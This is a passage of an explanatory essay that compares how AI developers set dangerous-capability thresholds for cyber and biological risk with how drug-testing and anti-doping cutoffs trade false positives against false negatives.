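When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google's staff and outside experts examine it more closely, much as a laboratory follows a positive screening test with mass spectrometry. They assess how near the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If they judge that the model is still far from that level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may instead include moving the alert threshold. A laboratory cannot move its cutoff when mass spectrometry fails to confirm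 a positive screen.

An alert threshold does not have to be a number. Google's can draw on test results, expert assessments and other information. The company gives no score for any of its levels and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

### OpenAI's High and Critical

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, defines two levels of cyberattack capability, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development, even if it plans no release.

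A model reaches High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model with tools reaches Critical if, without human help, it can develop zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". (Zero-day exploits attack flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about.) Such a model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out entirely new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

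OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the framework, but it was still using these two conditions in September 2026.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements, explains how it decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI measures proxies for the capability with evaluations that it can easily run on many models, and decides beforehand what performance would suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. Some of these tests can rule a threshold out but cannot establish that a model has reached it. To establish that, OpenAI adds evidence from expert testers and outside evaluators, and makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

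OpenAI has built in a safety margin by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. In federal drug testing, by contrast, a sample that screens positive but is not confirmed counts as negative.

Astra went through both stages. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. It tightened security and paused some internal work with the model. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

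Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On this set, Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. In later tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

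This evidence fits the threshold's wording fairly closely, because Astra produced the kind of exploit the definition describes. But the definition requires success in "many" systems, and OpenAI described expert-led tests on a browser and an operating system. Its staff had to judge that these were enough. The announcement gave no score at which Critical begins.

### What the words leave open

Other companies' thresholds are also mostly verbal. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compared the cyber thresholds in the companies' safety policies. They criticised qualifiers such as "meaningful" and "significant", which companies seldom define and can interpret differently as models improve. They found that the policies often left unclear whether the user was a novice or an expert, and what the model was being compared with. They also objected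 to treating a threshold as a strict yes-or-no point when the evidence supports only a probability.

A threshold written in words can be harder to interpret than a numeric cutoff such as HHS's 150 ng/mL. One threshold set by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, covers models that can "significantly help" capable groups build chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that many models already met this threshold if it was read literally. Anthropic thought this reading missed the risk it had in mind and said it would probably revise the text.

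A few companies put numbers in the definition of their threshold. Magic, which develops AI for writing software, set its cyber threshold partly at a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert attacker to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. Meta refers to flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find. A 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks, but OpenAI later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. These numbers describe effects outside the test, so a developer still has to work out which test score corresponds to, for example, a tenfold fall in an attacker's costs.

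### Anchors for a number

A score of 60 percent means little by itself, so developers compare it with something more familiar, such as the performance of skilled people. Meta's description of a dangerous cyber capability includes matching a professional at complex capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

Developers can also compare a model with earlier models. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and began planning as though each new model could reach its High level of cybersecurity risk. In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as High. The two earlier scores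 were a good reason to prepare, but they could not show at what score between 27 and 100 percent a model becomes dangerous.

For AI research, developers define the threshold by comparison with earlier models. OpenAI's definition involves a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's involves twice the normal rate of progress. Anterola and colleagues show that these can be equivalent. Twice the normal rate for a year produces one extra year of progress, and five times the normal rate for three months produces the same gain, as four extra quarters.

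They propose a common minimum of five times the earlier trend for at least three months, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. They tested this on Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, using Anthropic's own version of the index. It scored 161, up from the 145 that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored about four and a half months earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 and well short of five times. The method produces a clear number without any estimate of harm only because the companies had already defined this danger as a speed.

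Developers also compare people using the model with people using other tools, such as a search engine. This comparison is closest to the definition of uplift, but companies choose different baselines. OpenAI's baseline is what a biology novice could have done with the tools available in 2021. Google's baseline excludes generative AI, and Amazon's includes any other publicly available research or tools.

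### Reading a level off a difficulty curve

Even with an anchor, a developer has to reduce many test results to one capability level. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, from Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI systems, describes one method. Testers sort tasks by difficulty, run the model on each task several times, and calculate its success rate at each difficulty. The rate usually starts near 100 percent on the easiest tasks, falls over a middle range of difficulty, and ends near zero on the hardest. Testers choose a success rate in advance, such as 10 percent, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to that number.

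In an invented example, a model succeeds on 95 percent of tasks at difficulty 1, 80 percent at difficulty 2, 40 percent at 3, 12 percent at 4 and 3 percent at 5. If the developer defines the model's level as the difficulty at which it succeeds 10 percent of the time, a straight line between the last two points puts that level at about 4.2. If the developer uses 50 percent instead, the level is 2.75. A low rate makes sense if an attacker can easily try many times and needs to succeed only once. A higher rate makes sense if a failed attempt would expose the attacker.

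The method improves on a single average score, which would change if testers added more easy tasks. But it needs a difficulty scale, and human experts' ratings may not match how hard the tasks are for a model. Irregular also leaves the choice of which level is dangerous to a separate threat analysis. That analysis has to cover combinations of abilities, because an attacker may be able to reach the same goal in several ways. For example, a model that can only write deceptive emails poses little risk of an autonomous attack on a large company, but the risk rises sharply if it can also move from one computer to another inside the network.

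### Working back from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues tried to supply that missing step by calculating how much harm a model would add. For each kind of attack they estimate the expected harm in a year as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. They estimate this with and without AI, take the difference, and adjust it for how the developer releases the model.

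One of their ten kinds of attack is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals take over a company's network and demand payment. Without AI, the authors assume 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, at $4 million each:

50,000 × 0.50 × $4 million = $100 billion

They then suppose that anyone can use a model as capable as Mythos Preview through a public service. They assume that this adds 10 percent more attempts and that 60 percent of the extra attempts succeed:

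5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

The $12 billion is the estimated harm that AI adds. The estimate would double to $24 billion if the developer instead published the model's weights, which people could copy and strip of safeguards. It would be $6.6 billion with safety filters on the public service, $108 million if only vetted users had access, and close to zero if the model were used only inside the company.

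Only one of these inputs, the 60 percent, comes from a test of the model. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network six times out of ten. The number of attempts, the extra 10 percent, the cost of each attack and the effect of each kind of release are assumptions. The starting figures were chosen so that the ten kinds of attack would add up to $500 billion, an outside estimate of yearly damage from cybercrime with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

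The success rate is uncertain too. The paper also estimates it by multiplying the chances of getting through each phase of an attack, such as gaining entry and stealing data, which gives 0.084 instead of 0.60. It treats the sevenfold gap as an open question. With 0.084, the added harm would be $1.7 billion. The calculation also applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts. If AI raised everyone's success rate from 50 to 60 percent, 55,000 attempts would cause $132 billion of harm, $32 billion of it added by AI. Reasonable choices for a single kind of attack therefore give estimates of added harm that differ by a factor of about 19.

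The paper estimates that public access to Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year across all ten kinds of attack. It compares this with $1 billion, a figure from a California law that defines catastrophic risk partly by the property damage from a single incident, but acknowledges that a yearly total is not the same as one incident. By its estimate, safeguards would have to cut attackers' use of the model to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows to bring the added harm below $1 billion a year.

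The harm estimates exclude any benefit to defenders, who can also use AI. But even if AI defences removed three-quarters of the added harm from phishing and other low-skill attacks, $30.7 billion in harm would remain.

A more basic problem is that the total hardly depends on how well a model does in the simulated network. Low-skill attacks account for 73 percent of the total. By the paper's figures, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion, roughly 50 times the reference level. A threshold derived from these numbers would flag models that fail the test completely, so developers cannot use the calculation to decide which test score should count as dangerous.

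### A minimum for cyber

Anterola and colleagues instead base their proposed minimum on the test results, and say it would stand even if the dollar figures changed. A model would trigger stronger safeguards if it could complete the whole simulated attack at least some of the time with at most 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) and a fixed set of tools.

Four earlier models failed to complete the attack in 45 runs combined. GPT-5.5 then completed it in two of ten runs, and Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and added safeguards, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold to apply to Mythos Preview. Under a common minimum, both models would have triggered stronger safeguards. The dividing line was set at zero because any other figure, such as 5 percent, would need its own justification.

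HHS reasoned similarly when it set the cutoff for 6-acetylmorphine, the marker of heroin use, at the lowest concentration laboratories could reliably measure. In the network test, however, the lowest measurable ability depends on how many tokens the testers allow. Performance rose by up to 59 percent when models could use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that scores zero at one limit might succeed at a higher one.

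The number of runs also affects whether a model crosses the threshold. To avoid relying on a single lucky run, the paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But it uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which puts the lower end above zero whenever there is at least one success. For one success in ten runs, the 95 percent interval starts at about 0.25 percent. The rule is therefore equivalent to requiring at least one completion. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent would trigger it in about 40 percent of ten-run tests and 95 percent of sixty-run tests. The paper requires testers to fix the number of runs in advance but does not propose a number.

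The authors intend this as the lowest of several steps, with higher ones for finding flaws autonomously and for breaking into well-defended targets.

### Why there is no minimum for biology

In theory, the same formula works for a biological attack, with casualties in place of dollars. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage to get the chance of completing all six.

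Because the chances of success at each stage are multiplied together, the hardest stages limit the overall chance most. If attackers already get through the planning stage nine times out of ten, a perfect adviser on planning can raise their overall chance by no more than a ninth. Models have improved most at the stages that depend on information. Acquiring materials, preparing a weapon and delivering it depend more on physical access and practical skill, although automated laboratories and biological design software are reportedly weakening those barriers. Some stages can also be completed in several ways, which makes them easier than a single estimate would suggest.

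Researchers can check estimates about cyberattacks against records of breaches and known software flaws, but they have almost no data for checking experts' estimates about sophisticated biological attacks. The number of attempts a year is close to zero, nobody has observed how often a whole attack succeeds, and the casualties are hypothetical.

The paper also identifies no biology test comparable to the simulated network used for cyber. Such a test would need to leave room for higher scores, have been validated by several organisations, and cover an attack from beginning to end. Question sets cover only some stages, and models have reached the ceiling on some sets. Anthropic has run trials that come closer to covering the whole process, but outsiders cannot repeat them.

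They therefore describe a possible minimum without setting one. Experts would estimate a range for how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would repeatedly draw a value from each range and combine them. The threshold might be a doubling of the overall chance of success at the 90th percentile of the results, provided the help came at the physical and practical stages. Nobody has yet collected these estimates.

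### Combining evidence in a network

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using a Bayesian network to deal with scarce data. This is a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables leading into it. In a network for cyber risk, the variables might include how autonomously a model can work, how skilled attackers are and how good the defences are. Researchers set the initial probabilities from test results, incident records and expert opinion, giving more weight to experts who are more confident. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates the others.

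Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has two variables. Experts think there is a 30 percent chance that a model is highly autonomous. They think the chance that attackers could greatly expand their operations is 60 percent if the model is highly autonomous and 10 percent if it isn't. The overall probability that attackers could do this is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25. If new tests raise the chance of high autonomy to 80 percent, the overall probability becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. A developer could set its threshold on this overall probability instead of on any one test score.

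The method addresses the complaint about yes-or-no cutoffs, makes people write down their assumptions, and lets them find out which assumption affects the result most. But the probabilities are hard to estimate. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are often missing, that experts disagree, and that security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports. There is also no record of intolerable AI risks to check a finished network against, and someone has to update the network as attackers and models change.

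A network doesn't set the threshold either. If it estimates a 25 percent chance of a serious attack, people still have to decide whether that risk is tolerable. Jackson and colleagues regard this as a question for society, not statistics. When HHS faced a similar choice over opiates, it at least had counts of how many positives a higher cutoff would remove and how many proven heroin users it would miss.

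### No single molecule and no background level

Drug laboratories check their instruments against samples containing a known amount of the drug, and a cutoff of 100 ng/mL refers to the same substance in every donor. AI testers have nothing comparable, because an ability to help with cyberattacks has no unit and no pure sample. A score of 50 percent may reflect different abilities in different models, since two models can each answer half the questions correctly without sharing a single correct answer. The score can also reflect what a model memorised in training, which tools it had and how much computing time the testers allowed.

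AI evaluation also lacks a measured background level. To do the equivalent of the second-hand smoke experiments, researchers would run an evaluation on many harmless models and record how high they score. Nobody has done this for dangerous-capability tests, and it would be difficult because researchers would first need another way to know that the models were harmless. Years of public use without a disaster would be some evidence, but perhaps no capable attacker had tried to misuse the models. The 45 failed runs in the simulated network are a start because they show what four earlier models could not do, but they do not show that those models were safe.

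Developers can reply that their anchors partly fill this gap, since comparing a model with experts or with web search also shows what is ordinary. Expert scores are the least useful anchor for this purpose. Experts average about 22 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge. Anterola and colleagues list GPT-4o as scoring about 30 percent and as below OpenAI's High level for biology. A cutoff at the experts' score would have flagged GPT-4o. Either a model can beat experts on this test without being dangerous, or OpenAI rated GPT-4o too low, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

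Comparisons with web search are more useful, because they measure what people could do without the model. In a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, some teams planned a biological attack using a language model and the internet, while others used the internet alone. The study found no statistically significant difference in how workable their plans were. Like the volunteers who ate poppy seeds, the internet-only teams showed what results could occur without the thing the test was meant to detect.

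This background can shift, unlike the morphine content of poppy seeds, which does not rise when more people use heroin. If a company's baseline includes AI models that are already public, it rises with each new release, and Jackson and colleagues warn that a series of small increases could make an intolerable risk seem normal. Google avoids this in its definitions by leaving generative AI out of the baseline. But when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may take into account that competitors' models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards.

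## Weighing false positives against false negatives in drug testing

In the second-hand smoke experiments, one non-smoker's urine reached 57.5 ng/mL of cannabis metabolite. Every cannabis user's urine eventually falls below that concentration as the body clears the drug. Because readings from users and non-users overlap, no cutoff can fully separate the two groups. Raising the cutoff reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

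### Two overlapping groups

A hypothetical screening test shows how large this trade-off can be. Suppose non-users' readings follow a bell curve with an average of about 59 units, and users' readings follow one with an average of 133. Non-users' readings average above zero because the antibodies react slightly to other substances. Both curves have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20. At a cutoff of 100, the test has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. The table gives the results at several cutoffs for 10,000 people, 200 of whom are users.

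| Cutoff | Users caught | Users missed | Non-users testing positive | Share of positives that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 199 | 1 | 1,431 | 12% |
| 90 | 197 | 3 | 589 | 25% |
| 100 | 190 | 10 | 196 | 49% |
| 110 | 175 | 25 | 52 | 77% |
| 120 | 148 | 52 | 11 | 93% |

Raising the cutoff from 100 to 110 spares 144 non-users a false positive but misses 15 more users. Raising it again to 120 spares only 41 more non-users and misses another 27 users. The tradeoff worsens because few non-users test above 110, while most users do.

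Statisticians plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The horizontal axis is the false-positive rate, which is 100 percent minus the specificity, and the vertical axis is the sensitivity. Each cutoff gives one point. A very high cutoff puts the point in the bottom left corner, where nobody tests positive, and lowering the cutoff moves the point up and to the right until everybody does. Lowering the invented test's cutoff from 120 to 80 raises its sensitivity from 74 to 99.6 percent and its false-positive rate from 0.1 to 14.6 percent.

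A useless test's curve would follow the diagonal between the two corners, because lowering the cutoff would flag equal additional shares of users and non-users. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen user has a higher reading than a randomly chosen non-user. It is 0.5 for the useless test and about 0.996 for the invented test.

Changing the cutoff moves the test to another point on the same curve, which reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the laboratory needs a test whose readings for users and non-users overlap less, which has a curve closer to the top left corner. If more selective antibodies cut the standard deviation from 20 to 15, a cutoff of 100 would miss 3 users instead of 10 and wrongly flag 30 non-users instead of 196. A second test of a different kind can also help because it adds new information about the same sample.

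### How many positives are right

At a cutoff of 100, only 49 percent of the invented test's positives are correct, even though its area under the curve is 0.996. The test detects 190 of the 200 users, but it also gives a positive for 196 of the 9,800 non-users, or 2 percent. Because non-users outnumber users by 49 to 1, a small error rate among them produces about as many positives as a high detection rate among users.

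If 20 percent of the 10,000 people were users, the same test would catch 1,900 of the 2,000 users and give false positives for 160 of the 8,000 non-users. A positive would then be correct 92 percent of the time, although the test's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Negatives would be slightly less reliable, with 98.7 percent correct instead of 99.9 percent.

For a base rate p, the predictive value of a positive is

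p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

A base rate of 2 percent is realistic for a workplace. Feltmann, Villén and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing prevalence of illicit drug use among employees at Swedish workplaces*, analysed 25 years of urine samples from random and pre-employment tests and found that 1.3 percent were positive in 1994 and 5.6 percent in 2019. Those figures only approximate the share of users, because they count confirmed positives and include some prescription drugs. If they were the base rates, 38 percent of the invented test's positives would be correct in 1994 and 74 percent in 2019.

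Laboratories usually screen for each drug separately, so the relevant base rate is the one for that drug. In 2019, 2.36 percent of the Swedish samples tested for cannabis were positive, compared with 0.56 percent of those tested for cocaine. If a cocaine screening test had the invented error rates, about 21 percent of its positive results would be correct. At the 2014 cocaine rate of 0.04 percent, less than 2 percent of them would be correct.

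### What each error costs

Whether a 49 percent chance of being right is good enough depends on what happens to the person who tests positive. Let q be the probability that this person is a true case, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting on the result has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of q × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when

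q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The probability of drug use that justifies acting on a positive test depends only on how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. An employer who considers dismissing an innocent worker ten times as bad as missing a drug user should dismiss a worker only if the probability of use is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. At a treatment clinic, a false positive might lead to an awkward conversation and a repeat test, while a missed relapse could end in an overdose. If the clinic considers the missed relapse ten times as bad, it should act whenever the probability is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. A positive that is right 49 percent of the time is therefore enough for the clinic to talk to a patient, but not for the employer to dismiss a worker.

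The rule also gives a cutoff. The 49 percent is an average over all positives, and individual readings differ greatly. With 2 percent users, someone who reads exactly 100 on the invented test has only a 4 percent chance of being a user, while someone who reads 150 almost certainly is one. The best cutoff is the reading at which the probability of use reaches the level the rule requires. By Bayes' theorem, this is where the reading is

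(C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − p) / p

times as common among users as among non-users. This ratio is also the slope of the ROC curve at that point.

For the employer, with 2 percent users, the formula gives 10 × 49 = 490, which corresponds to a cutoff of about 129 on the invented test. For the clinic, with 20 percent users, it gives 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, which corresponds to a cutoff of about 91. If each tests 10,000 people, the employer would wrongly accuse about two non-users and miss about 85 of its 200 users. The clinic would have about 435 false positives to sort out and miss about 36 of its 2,000 users. Each would be wrong to adopt the other's cutoff, even though they use the same test.

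The difficult part is deciding how much weight to give each kind of error. Most of the harm from a false positive falls on the dismissed worker, so an employer who counts only its own losses will choose a cutoff that is too low. The harm also depends on what happens after a positive result. If a positive screening result leads only to a second laboratory test, a false positive does little harm beyond the price of that test, and even a cautious employer can use a low screening cutoff.

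### Errors depend on what counts as the truth

Clinics that want a low cutoff can point to Nickley, Pesce and Krock (2017), *A sensitive assay for urinary cocaine metabolite benzoylecgonine shows more positive results*. They tested urine from patients at pain-management and rehabilitation facilities, using a mass spectrometry method that could measure benzoylecgonine down to 5 ng/mL. The usual cutoffs are 150 ng/mL for screening and 100 ng/mL for confirmation. They repeated every measurement below 100 ng/mL in a separate run to check for contamination from stronger samples.

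The researchers found 4,252 samples above 5 ng/mL, of which 2,046 were above 100 ng/mL. The usual confirmatory cutoff of 100 ng/mL would therefore have missed the other 2,206, which they called a false-negative rate of 51.9 percent.

That rate counts every sample above 5 ng/mL as a true case of cocaine use. The researchers had no independent evidence of what the patients had taken, and no comparison group of known non-users to show how often innocent exposure produces a result above that level. The study therefore shows how many more positives a lower cutoff produces, but not how many are correct. All three researchers worked for Precision Diagnostics, a testing company with an interest in more sensitive tests.

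Even if all the patients had used cocaine, many may not have used it recently. The researchers followed three patients over several weeks and inferred from their steadily declining readings that they had not used again. One patient's concentration, adjusted for urine dilution, fell from 12,707 to 132 in three days but then took two more weeks to reach 4. The half-life lengthened from 11 hours at the start to 140 hours at the end.

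This slow final phase makes a very low cutoff extend the detection window much further than a constant half-life would suggest. Lowering the cutoff from 100 to 5 ng/mL adds about 4.3 half-lives, which is a day and a half if the half-life is eight hours but 18 days if it is 100 hours. A clinic checking for relapse could therefore get a positive from cocaine that a patient took before treatment began. Nickley and colleagues thought results between 5 and 100 ng/mL most likely came from less recent use, and suggested testing again a week later to see whether the concentration had fallen. This is a reasonable solution at a clinic, where a false positive may lead only to a second visit, but it would be much less reassuring to someone whose employer acts on the first result.

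The choice of ground truth had an even larger effect in a study of roadside THC tests. *Detection of Δ9 THC in oral fluid following vaporized cannabis* (Arkell, Kevin and colleagues, 2019) tested two devices that police use on drivers' saliva, the DrugWipe 5s and the DrugTest 5000. Fourteen adults who occasionally used cannabis attended three sessions at least a week apart and inhaled vapour from a different kind of cannabis at each: one rich in THC, one with equal amounts of THC and the non-intoxicating compound cannabidiol, and a placebo with less than 1 percent of either. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which kind was being used.

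The researchers collected saliva for laboratory analysis 10, 60, 120 and 180 minutes later, and used both devices immediately after each collection. Both devices had a cutoff of 10 ng/mL. The researchers checked the devices' results against mass spectrometry, using laboratory cutoffs of 10, 2 and 1 ng/mL.

| Device | Laboratory cutoff (ng/mL) | False positives | False negatives | Sensitivity | Specificity |
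|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugWipe | 10 | 9 | 26 | 45% | 92% |
| DrugWipe | 2 | 4 | 67 | 28% | 94% |
| DrugWipe | 1 | 0 | 88 | 25% | 100% |
| DrugTest | 10 | 17 | 15 | 67% | 86% |
| DrugTest | 2 | 7 | 51 | 44% | 90% |
| DrugTest | 1 | 1 | 70 | 40% | 98% |

The devices gave the same results throughout and only the laboratory cutoff changed, so the numbers do not show movement along an ROC curve, although they look like it. The DrugWipe produced 30 positives. With a laboratory cutoff of 10 ng/mL, 21 were correct, and with a cutoff of 1 ng/mL, all 30 were. Lowering the laboratory cutoff turned the device's false positives into true positives, and many of its true negatives into false negatives. A manufacturer could therefore report 100 percent specificity by choosing a low laboratory cutoff, without improving the device.

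A European study of drugged driving had recommended at least 80 percent for sensitivity, specificity and accuracy (the share of all results that are correct). Neither device reached all three targets at any of the laboratory cutoffs. Both did worst an hour after inhalation, when many concentrations were close to 10 ng/mL and only 65 percent of results were correct. But some errors occurred far from the cutoff, including a negative DrugWipe result when the laboratory sample contained 1,740 ng/mL. The device and the laboratory tested separate portions of saliva, and THC spreads unevenly in the mouth, so the device may have collected less THC.

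The counts may also be slightly wrong. The paper lists five samples above 10 ng/mL at three hours, but classifies every sample from that time as below the cutoff when counting errors. Correcting this would probably lower the devices' calculated sensitivity by a few percentage points.

Police want to catch impaired drivers, but saliva concentration is a poor guide to impairment. In a related experiment, the same 14 people still drove worse three and a half hours after inhaling cannabis, although by three hours their saliva usually contained too little THC for the laboratory to measure. If the test is meant to detect impairment, even a perfect measurement of THC would miss many impaired drivers. Arkell and colleagues write that a false positive can lead to the loss of a licence or a criminal conviction, while false negatives undermine a programme intended to deter drugged driving.

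### Samples close to the cutoff

A laboratory that measures the same sample many times will get varying results, and the standard uncertainty is roughly the standard deviation of those results. Suppose this uncertainty is 10 percent and the cutoff is 100 ng/mL. A sample that contains 80 ng/mL will test at or above the cutoff less than 1 percent of the time. A sample at 95 ng/mL will do so about 30 percent of the time, and one at exactly 100 ng/mL half the time.

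The reference standard has the same problem. In the saliva study, the laboratory's measurements varied by about 10 percent at 10 ng/mL. The lowest result that counted as a false negative was 10.1 ng/mL, so that error may have been the laboratory's rather than the device's.

In *Comparison of Immunoassay Results near Cutoff Values with LC-MS/MS*, Yurekli and Beginoglu (2026) studied difficult urine samples, each with at least one immunoassay result between 80 and 120 percent of the screening cutoff. They studied samples from 110 people on probation in Şanlıurfa, Turkey, between January and March 2026, and compared the immunoassay with mass spectrometry for seven classes of drug.

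| Drug class | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphetamines | 12 | 24 | 4 | 70 |
| Buprenorphine | 13 | 7 | 12 | 78 |
| Opioids | 6 | 28 | 8 | 68 |
| Cannabis | 0 | 0 | 24 | 86 |
| Cocaine | 1 | 3 | 0 | 106 |
| Benzodiazepines | 0 | 2 | 0 | 108 |
| Synthetic cannabinoids | 0 | 0 | 0 | 110 |

Only a third of the amphetamine positives and 18 percent of the opioid positives were correct. For cannabis, the immunoassay had no false positives but missed all 24 samples that mass spectrometry found positive. Some of these misses may have come from a difference between the two methods' cutoffs, or from dilute urine, which the researchers could not rule out. The last three drug classes in the table had too few true cases to judge how well the immunoassay detects them. The 100 percent sensitivity for cocaine comes from a single sample.

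Yurekli and Beginoglu warn that their figures do not describe how well immunoassays work in routine testing. They deliberately chose samples that were hard to classify, and a test looks worse when an unusually large share of cases are borderline, an effect called spectrum bias.

The invented test shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a researcher studied only people whose readings fell between 80 and 120, within 20 percent of the cutoff of 100. If 2 percent of the original 10,000 people were users, this group would contain about 51 users and 1,420 non-users. The test would catch 42 of the users and wrongly flag 185 of the non-users. Its sensitivity would appear to be 82 percent instead of 95, and its specificity 87 percent instead of 98. Only 18 percent of positives would be correct, compared with 49 percent in the whole group.

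The Turkish study's figures for each drug also combine borderline readings with easy ones. The researchers included any sample with a borderline result for at least one drug, and counted its results for all seven classes. A sample with a borderline opioid reading might have contained no cocaine, for example. The error rate among borderline readings could therefore be higher than the rate in the table. The study is good evidence that a borderline screening result needs confirmation, but someone planning a testing programme could not use it to predict how many errors to expect.

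### The margin in anti-doping

Athletes may use some medicines up to a limit. If a laboratory reported every measurement above the limit, an athlete whose urine contained exactly the permitted maximum would fail half the time. Anti-doping laboratories therefore add a margin for measurement error before they report a violation.

The World Anti-Doping Agency sets both numbers. It calls the permitted maximum T and the higher concentration that a result must exceed the decision limit. In its technical document on these limits, WADA (2020) gives the rule as

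decision limit = T + 1.645 × u

where u is the largest standard uncertainty that it allows a laboratory to have at T. In a bell curve, only 5 percent of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average. An athlete at exactly the permitted maximum therefore has no more than a 5 percent chance of exceeding the decision limit through measurement error alone. Duffy, Henderson and O'Brien (2023), in *The regulation of threshold levels for prohibited substances*, describe the same formula in the 2022 version of the document.

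For salbutamol, an asthma medicine, the permitted maximum is 1.00 microgram per millilitre, and the largest uncertainty WADA allows is 10 percent, or 0.10 micrograms per millilitre. The formula gives 1.1645, which WADA rounds up to 1.20. The rounding widens the margin to two standard uncertainties, so the chance of a false violation at the permitted maximum falls to about 2 percent. For formoterol, another asthma medicine, WADA allows an uncertainty of up to 15 percent, and the margin raises the limit from 40 to 50 nanograms per millilitre.

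The margin also increases false negatives. If the uncertainty is 10 percent, an athlete whose urine truly contains 1.10 micrograms of salbutamol per millilitre, above the permitted maximum, will test above the decision limit only about 18 percent of the time. By the cost rule, the margin is sensible for an organisation that considers punishing an innocent athlete much worse than missing a guilty one.

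WADA reduces the loss by using results between the two numbers to inform future testing. Laboratories report these results as negative, but advise the organisation responsible for the athlete to consider them when it plans further tests. An extra test harms an innocent athlete far less than a ban does, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it.

WADA also raises the decision limit when urine is unusually concentrated, since dehydration increases the reading without any extra drug use. In one of its examples, an athlete's urine contains 216.7 ng/mL of carboxy-THC, the cannabis metabolite. The usual decision limit is 180, but the concentrated urine raises it to 216. Laboratories must drop any digits after the third, so the result becomes 216 and the athlete passes because it does not exceed the limit. An athlete loses the protection if the laboratory finds a banned diuretic, a drug that can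 dilute urine. In that case, any identifiable amount of salbutamol or formoterol counts against an athlete who has no medical exemption for it.

The federal workplace programme has no such margin, so a sample at exactly the cutoff is positive. A margin matters less there because the cutoff does not mark a permitted amount. If a donor's urine contains 95 ng/mL of cocaine metabolite and the laboratory measures 100, the donor has still very probably taken cocaine. By contrast, an athlete at 95 percent of the salbutamol limit has followed the rules.

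The margin protects athletes only from measurement error, and the choice of permitted maximum can matter much more. According to the German Sport University Cologne's *Summary of Urinary Concentrations*, the maximum for carboxy-THC rose from 15 to 150 ng/mL in May 2013. The margin added to the new maximum is 30 ng/mL.

Most banned substances have no permitted maximum. Duffy and colleagues counted eight that did in the 2022 document. More than 30 others have a minimum reporting level, which can protect athletes who unknowingly took a contaminated medicine. Duffy and colleagues want WADA to consider a limit for every banned substance, but they acknowledge that a limit that clears an athlete who took a contaminated tablet will also clear one in the last days of deliberate doping, since either could produce a very low concentration.

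## How often a threshold on an AI score would be wrong

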